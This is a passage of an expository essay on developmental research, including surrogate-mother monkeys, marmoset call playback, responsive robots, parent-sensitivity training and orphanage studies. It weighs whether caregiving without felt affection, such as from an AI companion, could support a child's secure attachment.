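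Having either kind of surrogate did seem to help. Brunelli and colleagues compared all 12 infant monkeys with 10 from the year before, which had lived in similar conditions but had only a small stuffed animal. The infants with surrogates explored their surroundings by hand or mouth in 38% of the observation intervals, compared with 22% for the others. They clung to their cage-mates in 6% of intervals, compared with 11%. Excessive clinging is a common problem in monkeys that grow up with only other infants.

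This is weak evidence that responses add nothing to a surrogate that is good to hold. With six animals per group, the experiment could reveal only a large difference, and loose wires and flat batteries often silenced the responsive surrogates. Those surrogates also responded only to a press or a bite, so a frightened infant that screamed got no response. By Ainsworth's standard they were contingent but barely sensitive, and a more sensitive machine might have done more.

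A 1986 experiment suggests that infant monkeys benefit when a machine responds to them, even if it offers no comfort. Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux gave some infants devices that they could operate to get food, water and treats. Other infants received the same things at the same times, regardless of what they did. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy and explored a new room more readily.

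### Recorded parents for infant marmosets

Marmosets are small South American monkeys that live in close families and call to each other often. A newborn's contact calls are noisy and harsh, and over about two months they turn into the clear "phee" of an adult. In *Vocal learning via social reinforcement by infant marmoset monkeys*, Takahashi, Liao and Ghazanfar (2017) used a computer to answer infants' calls, to test whether parents speed up this change by answering.

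The experiment used three pairs of fraternal twins. *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development* (Varella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which reanalyzed the data, describes the procedure. Starting the day after birth, researchers took each infant away from its family for roughly 40 minutes about every other day. For the first 10 minutes, they usually just recorded its calls. For the next 30, a computer detected its contact calls and answered with recordings of its mother or father. The computer answered every contact call from one twin, picked at random, and only 10% of the other twin's. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, adds that the first twin heard each answer after one second, while the delays varied for the other.

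The twins who got more answers sounded like adults sooner. Varella and colleagues estimate that their calls changed from immature to mature at about day 9, compared with day 25 or 26 for their siblings. The 95% intervals, roughly 7 to 10 days and 14 to 34 days, do not overlap, but the study included only six animals. Takahashi and colleagues ruled out genetics, experiences around birth and body growth as explanations. The extra answers did not make the infants call more often.

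A computer that felt nothing for these infants therefore changed how they developed by playing them half an hour of well-timed sound every other day. Varella and colleagues also report that recorded calls had the same effect as calls from real parents, so a machine could stand in for a parent for this one purpose.

However, the infants spent the other 23 hours or so of each day with their families, who fed them, carried them and also answered their calls. The computer supplemented this care, and nobody tested whether it could replace it. It also played the voices of the infants' own parents. The twins differed in both the number and the timing of the answers they heard, so the experiment separates the effects of timing and quantity less cleanly than the one in which mothers smiled on cue.

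*Limiting parental feedback disrupts vocal development in marmoset monkeys* (Gultekin and Hage, 2017) compares two litters from the same parents. At three months, the researchers moved two infants out of the family cage to live with their brother, who had been hand-raised by a keeper. At 13 months, all three could make adult calls but still mixed them with infant cries and babbling. Their two younger siblings, who stayed with the parents, used only adult calls by seven months. Gultekin and Hage think the lack of parental responses is the most likely cause. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had five animals and the separation deprived the infants of much more than their parents' responses.

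Parents' answers seem to shape only some aspects of how marmosets call. According to *Vocal taking turns is premature at birth*, day-old marmosets can already produce immature versions of the species' calls. *Early development of turn-taking with parents shapes vocal acoustics* found that infants whose parents answered more often were no quicker to learn to take turns. In Princeton University's *Marmoset monkeys learn to call the same way human infants learn* (2017), Asif Ghazanfar, one of the researchers on the twin experiment, suggests why answers would speed up changes in the sound of the calls in particular. Several members of a marmoset family might provide care, and an infant who sounds mature sooner is more likely to get it. If so, the computer was training infants to ask for care that only their families could give.

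### Babies who smile at a mobile

The nearest equivalent for human babies is a crib mobile. In the early 1970s the psychologist John Watson fitted the cribs of eight-week-olds with pressure-sensing pillows. Some babies could turn the mobile by pressing their heads against the pillow. For others, the mobile either turned regardless of what they did or stayed still. The babies had the mobiles at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks.

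The babies who could move their mobile by pressing the pillow learned to press it more often, and the others did not. To Watson's surprise, the mothers reported that within days these babies were also smiling and cooing at the mobile as if it were a person. He proposed that babies come to care about people because people are usually the ones who respond to them.

If Watson was right, young babies recognise a social partner partly by whether it responds to what they do, and a machine can respond in that way. His mobile had no face, voice or warmth, so little else about it could explain the smiles. But babies may also smile because they have mastered something, and the mothers who reported the smiles knew which mobile their baby had. Watson also didn't show that a baby would want the mobile when he was hungry or frightened. The babies it delighted by responding were already content. Harlow's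 cloth figure calmed frightened infant monkeys without ever responding to them, so comforting an infant may depend on different things from playing with him.

### Toddlers and a responsive robot

Older children can walk away from a machine that bores or worries them. In *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”*, Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2009) introduced Keepon, a soft rubber robot 12 centimeters tall, to 16 Japanese children aged two to three. Keepon can turn, nod, rock and bob, and it has cameras for eyes.

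For eight of the children, Keepon looked back when they looked at it, followed their gaze to a toy, nodded when they spoke and bobbed when they touched it. The computer stored each sequence of movements and replayed it to another child of the same sex and nearly the same age. Both children in a pair saw identical movements, but Keepon was responding only to the first child. The double-video experiments with mothers used the same logic, but with a television screen between mother and child.

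Over the 400 seconds that the researchers analyzed, the two groups did not differ reliably in how long they looked at Keepon or stayed near it. But children who got the replay looked at the robot much less after the first 200 seconds, while children with the responsive robot showed no such decline.

At first, though, the children with the responsive robot tended to stay close to their mothers. Yamamoto and colleagues relate this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that a thing becomes unsettling when it is almost but not quite human. Keepon looks like a small yellow snowman, and they suggest that its humanlike reactions clashed with its appearance. A simpler explanation may be that toddlers often stay near their mothers while they assess a stranger, and a robot that looks back at them is more like a stranger than one that doesn't. In that case, the children were using their mothers as a secure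 base from which to explore the robot. I would treat both explanations with caution, since the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance and each group had only eight children.

Wariness of this kind can pass. In 2007 Fumihide Tanaka, Aaron Cicourel and Javier Movellan reported on a small humanoid robot, QRIO, that joined a California classroom of children under two for 45 sessions over five months. The children gradually came to treat it more like a classmate than a toy. They lost interest while it ran through a predictable routine and regained it when the robot resumed its fuller range of behavior. When it lay down, some of them covered it with a blanket and said "night-night".

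A researcher at a computer steered the responsive Keepon, and people partly controlled QRIO, so the children were reacting to machines guided at least partly by human judgment. The studies show that small children will accept responses from something that is plainly not a person, but not how well a machine can choose those responses on its own.

### Learning to talk from a screen

Research on language learning addresses the same question in the opposite way, by keeping the person but removing her physical presence. The recorded speakers in the Mandarin experiment were neither present nor able to respond to the babies, whereas a person on a video call can respond. In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to children aged 24 to 30 months. The children learned the verbs from a person in the room and from a person on a video call, but not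 from a recording of a person talking to another child.

Georgene Troseth and colleagues had found something similar in 2006. Two-year-olds who had chatted with a woman over a live video link were more likely to use what she told them to find a hidden toy than children who had watched a recording. So by age two, children learn less from screens partly because the people on them don't usually respond. Birulés, Goupil and colleagues point out in *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* (2023) that virtually all screen studies of how babies use talking faces have shown them faces that cannot react.

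Birulés and colleagues also note that babies in screen studies spend between 30% and 90% of their time looking at the face, whereas faces make up only 10% to 30% of what they see during ordinary play. That share seems to fall as they get older and more interested in objects. A talking toy with a fixed plush face may therefore be at less of a disadvantage with a one-year-old than those studies suggest.

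The partner on a video call is still a person who may enjoy the child's company. In an experiment published in 2022 by Ying Xu and colleagues, children aged three to six listened to a story, and either an adult or a conversational agent in a smart speaker stopped to ask questions and respond to the answers. The agent was far simpler than current chatbots, but its questions improved the children's understanding of the story about as much as the adult's did. Suitable responses from a machine can therefore be enough to help children follow a story, at least over a single session.

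### Comfort in distress

Machines have thus helped young animals and children to practice sounds, explore, stay interested and follow a story. A five-year-old who tells her toy that she is afraid of the dark wants comfort. The best evidence that an unfeeling object can serve as a safe haven still comes from Harlow's monkeys. They could cling to their surrogate's body, and it could not misunderstand them because it never answered.

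In a trial published in 2019, 54 patients aged three to ten at a Boston children's hospital each received a robotic teddy bear, an animated bear on a tablet or an ordinary plush bear. Children who got the robot were more joyful than the others. But a hidden person operated the robot, and being cheerful during a visit is different from being able to calm down after a fright.

None of these experiments made a responsive machine a child's main source of comfort, and it would be wrong to try. In a more modest trial, researchers could give some families a responsive toy and others the same toy with its responses switched off, as Brunelli and colleagues did with monkeys. Over a few months, they could compare how quickly the children calmed down after ordinary scrapes and bad dreams, and check whether those with the responsive toy still went to their parents.

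## Studies of sensitive caregiving and trials that train it

Ordinary parents differ widely in how well they respond to their children, and hundreds of studies have scored those differences. Some also coached a randomly chosen group of parents and checked whether their children became more secure. Researchers can't remove a parent's love in these studies, as Harlow did by using cloth figures, but they can measure whether a human child comes to trust someone for comfort, which the experiments with machines barely examined.

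### What observers score

Ainsworth's raters worked from written accounts of home visits, including five four-hour visits in the last three months of a baby's first year. Mesman and Emmen (2013), in *Mary Ainsworth's legacy*, report that researchers now usually watch a parent and child for 10 to 30 minutes, most often during play. According to an editor's note published with Ainsworth's scales, 10 to 15 minutes is very unlikely to be enough.

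A mother earns a high score partly by responding for long enough to satisfy her baby. If he wants to be held, she holds him long enough that he doesn't reach up again as soon as she puts him down. A mother whose responses seem suitable but end too soon may get only 3 out of 9. A toy that offers one soothing sentence and then suggests a game could lose points for the same reason.

Observers can score all this without knowing what the mother feels. Ainsworth tried to find out how mothers saw their babies, partly through brief interviews. But *The insightfulness assessment*, a chapter on the thinking behind sensitive care, notes that later researchers mostly watched behavior and inferred the rest.

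Ainsworth's descriptions of her highest and lowest sensitivity scores don't mention positive emotion, such as smiling or an affectionate tone. But Mesman and Emmen found about 50 instruments for observing sensitivity, and seven of the eight that researchers use most do count it. Observers can rate only the warmth a parent shows, though, and a machine with a pleasant voice can show some too.

In *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment*, O'Neill, Badovinac and colleagues (2021) pooled 21 samples with 3,847 children. On scales of sensitivity alone, the caregivers of children with better attachment scored 0.46 to 0.59 standard deviations higher than other caregivers. On measures that combined sensitivity with warmth and other qualities, the gap was 0.34 to 0.49. The researchers had expected the combined measures to predict attachment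 better, as they should if displayed warmth mattered a great deal. The two ranges overlap, and the combined measures differed in more than warmth, so this doesn't prove that warmth is unimportant. It does suggest that reading the child correctly and responding well account for most of the observable link between caregiving and attachment.

### How closely sensitivity and security go together

*Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024), a meta-analysis by Sheri Madigan and colleagues, pools 174 samples with 22,914 participants. The correlation between a caregiver's sensitivity and a child's attachment security was .25 (95% interval .22 to .28). It was .26 for mothers and .21 for fathers, a difference that could be due to chance. Less sensitive mothers more often had children in each of the insecure classes, and the link was strongest for avoidant attachment (.24) and weakest for resistant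 attachment (.12).

A correlation of 0 means that one measure doesn't help you predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that you can predict the other exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so with a correlation of .25, differences in measured sensitivity account for about 6% of the differences in security. The link looks more substantial as a count of children than as a percentage. Suppose there are 400 children and half of them are secure, which is close to the real share.

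| | Secure | Insecure or disorganized |
|---|---|---|
| **200 children with more sensitive parents** | 125 | 75 |
| **200 children with less sensitive parents** | 75 | 125 |

The table slightly overstates the link because it treats sensitivity and security as things a family either has or lacks. If both are matters of degree and we split each at its midpoint, the top left box would hold about 116 children. Either way, children with more sensitive parents are noticeably more likely to be secure, though many are still insecure.

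Sensitivity is also correlated with other outcomes. Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, combined the data behind ten meta-analyses, covering 473 studies from 35 countries. They found correlations of .25 with attachment security, .26 with language, .23 with cognition and −.07 with socioemotional problems such as anxiety and aggression. Children of more sensitive caregivers thus had slightly fewer of these problems, but sensitivity accounted for only about half of one percent of the variation in them.

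Ainsworth's measure of sensitivity, which she devised to explain attachment, predicts children's language skills about as well as it predicts their security. Nivison and colleagues suggest that the usual setting is partly responsible, since a parent who names the animals in a picture book is also teaching language while observers score her sensitivity. Some evidence indicates that sensitivity predicts attachment better when observers score it while the child is upset. Anyone testing how well a talking toy comforts children should therefore watch it with a child who is upset.

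### From correlation to cause

These correlations don't show that sensitive care makes children secure. An easygoing baby's signals may be easier for a parent to interpret and respond to, and genes that parents and children share could affect both the care and the security. Loving parents may also respond better and give their children something else that observers don't score, which is the most awkward possibility for the question about AI companions.

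Comparing siblings removes some of these doubts. In one study that Nivison and colleagues describe, the sibling who got more sensitive care from their mother made faster progress in understanding language. The siblings had the same mother, so differences between families can't explain the result. But a mother may have felt closer to one child than the other, and a talkative child may be easier to respond to.

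Random assignment is a better test. In 2003 Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Femmie Juffer published a meta-analysis of programs meant to make parents more sensitive. According to *Randomized Video-Feedback Intervention in Home-Based Childcare* (Groeneveld, Vermeer and colleagues, 2016), the meta-analysis found that in randomized trials the programs improved parenting by 0.33 standard deviations and reduced attachment insecurity by 0.20. This means the average trained parent does better than about 63% of untrained parents, and the average child of a trained parent is more secure than about 58% of children of untrained parents.

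Programs with fewer than five sessions improved sensitivity more than those with more than 16, with effect sizes of 0.42 and 0.21. Programs that showed parents videos of themselves also did somewhat better than the rest. The same researchers therefore developed a short program based on video.

### Video-feedback training

The program is called Video-feedback Intervention to promote Positive Parenting and Sensitive Discipline, or VIPP-SD. Van IJzendoorn, Schuengel and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Improving parenting, child attachment, and externalizing behaviors*. A trained visitor usually comes to the family's home six times, for an hour or more each time. She films the parent and child as they play, eat or tidy up, or while the child has to leave an attractive object alone. Between visits she chooses clips and prepares comments, and at the next visit she and the parent watch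 the clips.

On the first two visits she concentrates on what the child is doing and on what the parent already does well. She points out the difference between a child who wants comfort and one who wants to explore. She also "speaks for the child", saying what he seems to want at a given moment, so that the parent notices signals that went by too fast in real life.

On the third and fourth visits, the visitor also shows clips in which the parent handled things badly, and they discuss what else the parent could have done. She picks out sequences in which the child signals, the parent responds well and the child brightens or calms down. The idea is that parents who learn to notice the child's reaction to their response can keep learning from their children after the visits end. She also coaches parents to set limits by distracting the child, explaining the reason for a rule, praising good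 behavior and showing sympathy while holding firm. She reviews everything with them on the last two visits.

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues pooled the program's first 25 randomized trials, which involved more than 2,000 parents and other caregivers. The table gives the effects as correlations.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive parenting and discipline | 24 | .18 (.12 to .23) |
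| Parents' attitudes to sensitive care and discipline | 9 | .16 (.09 to .23) |
| Attachment security | 11 | .23 (.11 to .34) |
| Fewer behavior problems | 9 | .07 (−.04 to .19) |

An effect of .18 on parenting means that about one in five families who get the training improves substantially and would not have done so without it. The true effect may be smaller, because small trials with disappointing results seem to be missing from the literature. Correcting for that lowers the estimate to .11. Only seven of the 25 trials had enough families to detect an effect of the expected size. Two people who helped develop VIPP-SD coauthored the meta-analysis and nearly half of the trials, though trials without the developers did not give reliably different results. An earlier review of video-feedback programs, including some based on other theories, found little evidence that they improved attachment,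 but only four of its studies had measured it.

Still, training parents probably makes some children more secure. It is less clear that it does so by making the parents more sensitive. Trials with bigger gains in parenting tended to have bigger gains in security, but with 11 trials that pattern could easily be chance. In one of them, parenting improved a lot but attachment did not change.

The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. If training worked only through the sensitivity that observers score, its effect on security should be roughly its effect on parenting times the correlation between sensitivity and security. That is .18 × .25, or about .05, but the trials found .23. Even the bottom of the interval, .11, is more than twice the expected figure. The 2003 meta-analysis has a similar gap, with .04 expected and .10 found.

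Crude measurement may explain part of the gap, because noisy scores understate both how much parents change and how much the change matters. The training may also affect children in ways a short film doesn't capture. Parents might become more dependable when nobody is filming, or they might become fonder of the child.

### Training a paid caregiver

Most of these trials trained parents, who usually love their children. Groeneveld and colleagues instead studied Dutch women who looked after small groups of other people's children in their own homes. They chose caregivers who had scored low on sensitivity and followed one child in each caregiver's group. Twenty-three caregivers got six visits with an adapted version of the video training, and 24 got six phone calls.

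The training improved the general quality of care by 0.76 standard deviations and the caregivers' attitudes by 0.69. It did not reliably improve the caregivers' observed sensitivity or the children's wellbeing overall, measured by how safe, relaxed and absorbed they seemed. Among children who had been with the same caregiver for longer, wellbeing improved only if she had been trained. Newer children improved in both groups, presumably because they were settling in.

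One explanation is that better care takes time to have an effect, because a child first has to learn what to expect from this particular woman. The length of a relationship would then matter in its own right. But the result comes from only 47 children, and because the caregivers' sensitivity hardly changed, it is hard to say what helped the children who had been with them longer.

Being paid also doesn't make a caregiver unfeeling. Some childcare workers become devoted to the children, and this trial didn't measure the workers' affection or commitment. The same is true of orphanage staff, whom researchers have trained in other studies.

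### Learning who brings relief

The best theoretical case that responsiveness is enough comes from psychologists who explain attachment as a kind of learning. Bowlby thought children build expectations of their caregivers from experience, but he said little about how. *A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory* (Bosmans, Van Vlierberghe et al., 2022) proposes a mechanism already studied in research on fear.

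Suppose a girl has learned to expect something awful in the dark. On nights when her father comes in, the awful thing doesn't happen and she calms down. After enough of these nights, her father becomes a safety signal, and the sound of his footsteps alone makes her expect relief. Each time he helps her when she is upset is another learning trial. She also learns that calling out for him brings comfort, so she calls again the next time.

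The theory explains insecure attachment in the same way. If the father comes only on some nights, the child's calls are rewarded just often enough that she keeps calling. Behavior that is rewarded occasionally and unpredictably becomes frequent and very hard to extinguish, which would account for the clinging of resistant children. If he comes but is irritable, her calls bring rejection, and she learns to hide her distress, as avoidant children do.

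In this mechanism, the girl learns from what happens after she is upset, regardless of what her father feels. Two caregivers who relieved her distress equally often should therefore be equally good safety signals. Bosmans and colleagues expect that, for younger children, training parents to respond more supportively is probably enough to make attachment more secure. Harlow's infant monkeys also fit the theory, since the cloth figure that relieved their fear became their secure base.

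The training trials add to this case, because six visits seem to make children more secure but are unlikely to make a parent love a child she didn't love before. The training can also work without improving parents' mood. O'Farrelly, Watt and colleagues (2021), in *A Brief Home-Based Parenting Intervention to Reduce Behavior Problems in Young Children*, tested VIPP-SD with 300 British families whose one- and two-year-olds had many behavior problems. Five months later, children in the trained families had somewhat fewer problems than children in the other families (0.20 standard deviations), but the mothers' mood and anxiety did not differ between the two groups.

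On this theory, an AI companion could become a safety signal for a small child if it reliably brought her relief, which would be hard for it to do because it can't pick her up. The theory predicts, though nobody has tested this, that if it soothed her on some nights and misunderstood her on others, she would keep going back to it without coming to trust it. A parent might then mistake her constant use for a secure bond.

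### What the child makes of it

The learning theory includes the child's feelings but not the caregiver's. Bosmans and colleagues describe two rewards for seeking comfort, relief from distress and "feeling cared for". In a baby, the second may amount to little more than being warm, held and no longer upset. In an older child, it depends partly on what she believes about the other person, so perceived care becomes part of the mechanism.

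Bosmans and colleagues think training parents alone may fail with older children, because by about age seven a child who has often felt rejected may expect rejection so firmly that she doesn't notice when her parents begin to respond better. They recommend bringing parent and child together for emotionally charged conversations in which the child expects to be let down and isn't. If a child's beliefs can cancel out a real improvement in a parent's behavior, they might also weaken the effect of a kind reply from a toy she knows is a machine.

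Some evidence suggests that perceived care matters by early adolescence. Nivison and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of children aged 12 on average, which found that those who saw their parents as warm tended to be better adjusted. The correlations were .33 for mothers and .34 for fathers, much stronger than the link between observed sensitivity and socioemotional problems. These correlations are probably too high, because the same children often described both their parents and themselves, and an unhappy child may see both more negatively.

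The theory also doesn't cover disorganized attachment, which Bosmans and colleagues set aside because too much about it is unsettled. That leaves out nearly a quarter of the children in the pooled Strange Situation studies, including many of those who most need a dependable source of comfort.

### Room for felt care

VIPP-SD does more than train behavior. Goldstein's mothers smiled when a voice in their headphones told them to, but VIPP-SD visitors encourage parents to see things through the child's eyes and share his emotions. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues list empathy among the ways the program may work. A father who sees on film how hard his son tried to put the blocks away may respond more gently afterwards because he feels more tenderly toward the boy. Unchanged scores for mood and anxiety don't rule this out, since a mother can be as anxious as before and still enjoy her child more.

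Evidence that a parent's tenderness helps a child would not count against machines if tenderness helps only by improving what the parent does. Felt care matters separately only if it affects the child in some way that observers' scores of the parent's behavior don't capture.

There is room for such a route because measured sensitivity leaves about 94% of the variation in security unexplained, though much of this unexplained variation is probably measurement error. The Madigan meta-analysis found stronger links in studies that watched mothers for longer and whose observers agreed more. If 30% of the variation in each measure were noise, for example, the true correlation would be about .36 and sensitivity would explain 13% of the variation in security.

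Genes don't seem to account for most of the remaining variation. According to Nivison and colleagues, studies of early attachment tend to find a strong influence from the environment that siblings share. That environment includes parents' affection, but also their quarrels, their money troubles and any grandparents living nearby, so the unexplained variation isn't evidence for any one of these. To find out whether felt care explains some of the variation, researchers have to measure that care alongside what parents do.

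Even with a perfect measure of sensitivity, these studies would be limited because every caregiver in them was human. All of them had faces and arms, and nearly all presumably felt something for the child. The trials therefore show that children benefit from more responsive care when some affection is probably already there. They don't show whether such care would help without affection, so applying the result to a caregiver with no feelings means extrapolating beyond anyone the researchers observed.

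## Children raised in institutions

Many orphanage nurses work shifts, look after a dozen babies at once and are told not to grow fond of any of them. They come closer than almost any parent to giving care without affection. Psychologists have tested children raised this way since the 1930s, and a few have changed part of the care to measure the effect.

### What the institutions lacked

*The Development and Care of Institutionally Reared Children* (Groark, Groza and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that between two and eight million children live in institutions. *Children in Institutional Care* (van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, 2011) follows the psychologist Megan Gunnar in sorting institutions into three groups by quality of care. The worst deprive children of food, medical care, stimulation and relationships. Others keep children fed and healthy but give them little to do and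 little company. The better ones meet every need except a lasting relationship with the same caregivers.

A typical ward holds 9 to 16 children, with at least eight for each caregiver on duty. Staff work long shifts followed by days off, and children move to a new ward as they grow, so a child may have 50 to 100 caregivers in the first 19 months. Caregivers spend most of their time feeding, changing and cleaning. At the Metera Babies Center in Athens, which fed its children well, infants spent 17.5 hours a day in bed and 3.5 hours playing. The staff there were less sensitive than mothers even when caring for only one child, so short staffing does not fully explain the poor care.

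Children in institutions do badly on most measures. In a meta-analysis of 75 studies from 19 countries, their average IQ was 84, compared with 104 for children in families. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report that in six studies that used the Strange Situation with the children's favorite caregiver, 17% were securely attached and 73% were disorganized, roughly three times the worldwide share.

Some of the children classified as disorganized may have had no attachment at all. The Strange Situation is designed for children who have a bond with the adult who leaves and returns. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2015), in *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, warn that observers can mistake the lack of any bond for a disorganized one.

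The institutions may not have caused all of these problems. Many of the children were born early or ill, had mothers who drank during pregnancy, or came from neglectful homes. But Groark, Groza and colleagues point out that the children catch up quickly once they join a family, that those who stay longer tend to have worse problems, and that improving an institution helps the children in it develop better.

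Lasting harm also seems to take a while to set in. Children adopted early enough have no more long-term problems than children who never lived in an institution. The risk jumped for children adopted after about six months of age from the worst Romanian orphanages, and after about 18 months from Russian ones that met their physical needs.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

The best evidence that institutions themselves do harm comes from Romania, where the researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began a randomized trial in 2001. They screened 187 children in six Bucharest institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, leaving 136 who were between 6 and 31 months old. They drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution.

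Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the team recruited 56 families and supported them with money, social workers and advice from psychologists. The team encouraged the foster parents to commit psychologically to the child as well as meet practical needs. The Romanian authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the researchers kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study.

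Fox, Nelson and Zeanah (2017), in *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment*, report that before the trial divided the children into groups, coders who did not know where each child lived rated how fully formed the child's attachment was, from 1 to 5. Every child in a comparison group from Bucharest families scored 5 with their mother, but only 3% of the institutional children scored 5 with their favorite caregiver. Some showed no sign of attachment to anyone, which was surprising because Bowlby and Ainsworth had expected infants to become attached even to an adult who mistreated them.

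At 42 months, 49.2% of children in the foster care group were securely attached, compared with 17.5% in the usual-care group. So about a third of the foster children were secure only because they had been placed in foster care. The foster care figure is close to the worldwide share of securely attached children, although most of the group had spent the better part of two years in an institution. Children placed before age two were more often secure than those placed later.

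*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues, 2023) combined nearly 20 years of results, comprising 7,088 observations of IQ, growth, brain activity and psychological problems. Children assigned to foster care had higher IQs, grew better and had fewer psychological problems. The largest effects, between 0.35 and 0.60 standard deviations, were on IQ and on disorders of attachment and social behavior. They stayed about the same size from the age of 30 months to the late teens.

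Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) found that the foster care group still scored 9 IQ points higher than the usual-care group at age 18. By then, all but 13 children in the usual-care group had also moved to families. The gap is therefore mostly between children who joined a family early and those who joined one later, so the trial probably understates the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

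Early results suggested that age at placement mattered a great deal. *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children*, the project's 2007 report, found the biggest gains in the children who moved youngest. King and colleagues found that this advantage had faded by adolescence, while the gap between children who stayed with their original foster family and those who left had grown. More than half had left by the age of 16 to 18, and those who had stayed were doing better. The two groups had looked alike at the start of the trial, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because difficult children lost their placements more often. The result fits the view that it matters how long a caregiver stays.

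Foster care changed almost everything in these children's lives at once. It gave them parents who responded to them, stayed with them and probably loved them, as well as toys, outings and a bedroom. The trial is strong evidence that a family is better than the institutions Bucharest had at the time, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the foster parents' affection.

### Training and steadier staff in St. Petersburg

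Researchers in Russia and the United States tried to separate some of these ingredients by improving the institutions. They worked in three baby homes in St. Petersburg, which house children up to age four. *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development* (Groark, McCall and colleagues, 2003) reports that the homes provided adequate food, medical care and toys, although the toys were usually on shelves, sometimes labeled.

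The children lacked someone who responded to them. In three hours of observation, caregivers spent a total of 2.3 minutes reacting to something a baby did if the baby was under three months old, and 1.1 minutes if the baby was older. Crying went unanswered for 10 to 12 minutes. Staff kept their distance on purpose because they expected the children to go on to harsher orphanages, where an attached child would find it harder to adapt. They also wanted to spare themselves the pain of parting.

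In one home, the team trained the staff in warm, responsive care and reorganized their work. It split groups of 12 to 14 children into groups of about six, each with two primary caregivers, at least one of whom was there every day. Children no longer moved to a new ward at set ages. For two hours a day, the primary caregivers played with their own group and nobody could interrupt. A second home got only the training, and a third carried on as before.

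*Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (Hawk, McCall and colleagues, 2018) compared how fast children developed in the three homes. The table covers children who arrived soon after birth and had never lived in a family. It shows how many more points they gained per month than similar children in the unchanged home. On these tests, 15 points is one standard deviation in the general population.

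| Skill | Training only | Training and steadier caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Communication | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Cognitive | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Some of the advantage came from decline in the unchanged home, where children's social and communication scores fell by more than two points a month as they dropped further behind other children their age. Those scores held roughly steady with training alone and rose when children also had steadier caregivers.

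Hawk and colleagues conclude that sensitive care matters more for cognitive development and consistent caregivers matter more for social and emotional development. The claim about consistent caregivers is better supported. Children in the two improved homes began with similar social scores, and those with steadier caregivers then gained about two points a month more than the others. Cognitive gains did not differ reliably between the two homes, and children in the training-only home had more room to improve because they started with lower cognitive scores.

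Even the social result does not show the effect of consistency alone. Observers rated caregivers in the reorganized home as more skilled than those who received only the training, although both groups had learned the material. It is probably easier to read a baby's signals when you saw him yesterday and have five others to watch instead of a dozen. The project also had only one home of each kind and did not assign them at random, so some of the differences may come from the homes themselves.

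The gains in the reorganized home were nonetheless broad. In the 2003 report, children without disabilities scored about 10% higher overall than their age and earlier scores predicted. Children with severe disabilities, whom the staff had neglected most, scored about 40% higher. McCall, Groark and colleagues add in *Early Caregiver-Child Interaction and Children's Development* that the children also grew better, although nobody had changed their food or medical care. Some of the benefits lasted after the children moved to families.

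### What happened to the staff's feelings

The St. Petersburg team also measured how the caregivers felt. Before the project, many in the first home were anxious, a few were seriously depressed, and staff worried that the changes would mean more work. Among the 63 caregivers the team assessed both before and after the changes, anxiety and depression fell overall, with the clearest drop in their usual level of anxiety. The caregivers became less rigid and less insistent on obedience. Observers saw about 10% more warmth and involvement with the children than expected without the changes.

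The staff's feelings improved along with their behavior, which makes it hard to credit the behavior alone. The two may have reinforced each other, since a baby who smiles back makes the work more pleasant. The measures also don't establish that the staff cared about the children, because a nurse can be less anxious without loving them, and a warm manner can come from training. These early results cover one home before and after the changes, with no comparison group, so something else may have improved the staff's mood.

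A study in a Romanian institution came closer to measuring affection. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis describe how Anna Smyke, Adriana Dumitrescu and Charles Zeanah compared an ordinary unit with a pilot unit in which fewer adults looked after each child. Children in the ordinary unit showed more signs of attachment disorder. Children whom a caregiver named as her favorite showed fewer signs than other children.

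We would expect this if a caregiver's fondness protects a child, but also if favorites simply get more cuddles and conversation, or if nurses take to the children who are already the most sociable. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, but it does show that affection can develop on a crowded ward, and that it may go to only some children.

*Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* (Martins, Porto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 publications on other attempts to improve institutions, most of them on training staff in responsive care. Children generally benefited, but the programs differed too much for the reviewers to identify which parts were responsible. In one Indian orphanage, a daily 90-minute play session made the children more active and responsive. The caregivers objected to the extra work at first but were enthusiastic by the end.

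### Good nurseries that discouraged close bonds

The psychologist Barbara Tizard followed children who had entered British residential nurseries of the 1960s and 1970s as babies. The nurseries provided plenty of play and conversation. According to The Therapeutic Care Journal's review of her book *Adoption: A Second Chance*, they had generous staffing and good surroundings but discouraged personal relationships, and student nurses often moved from group to group. Some nurseries gave each child a "special nurse". By the age of two, the average child had had about 24 caregivers who each stayed for at least a week, and by four and a half, about 50.

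The children's intelligence did not suffer much. Tizard and her colleague Rees reported in 1974 that four-year-olds still in the nurseries had an average IQ of about 105. Adopted children averaged about 115, and those who had returned to their own parents about 100. Adoptive parents tended to be better off and may have chosen brighter children, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure the effect of adoption. But the nursery children's average was about 20 points above the average for institutions worldwide. A changing group of adults who talk and play with a child can apparently support normal intelligence even if none of them is devoted to her.

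*Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005) cites Tizard's descriptions of 26 four-year-olds who had stayed in the nurseries. Eight had formed an attachment to a particular caregiver. Ten approached relative strangers as readily as people they knew, and the other eight were withdrawn and unresponsive.

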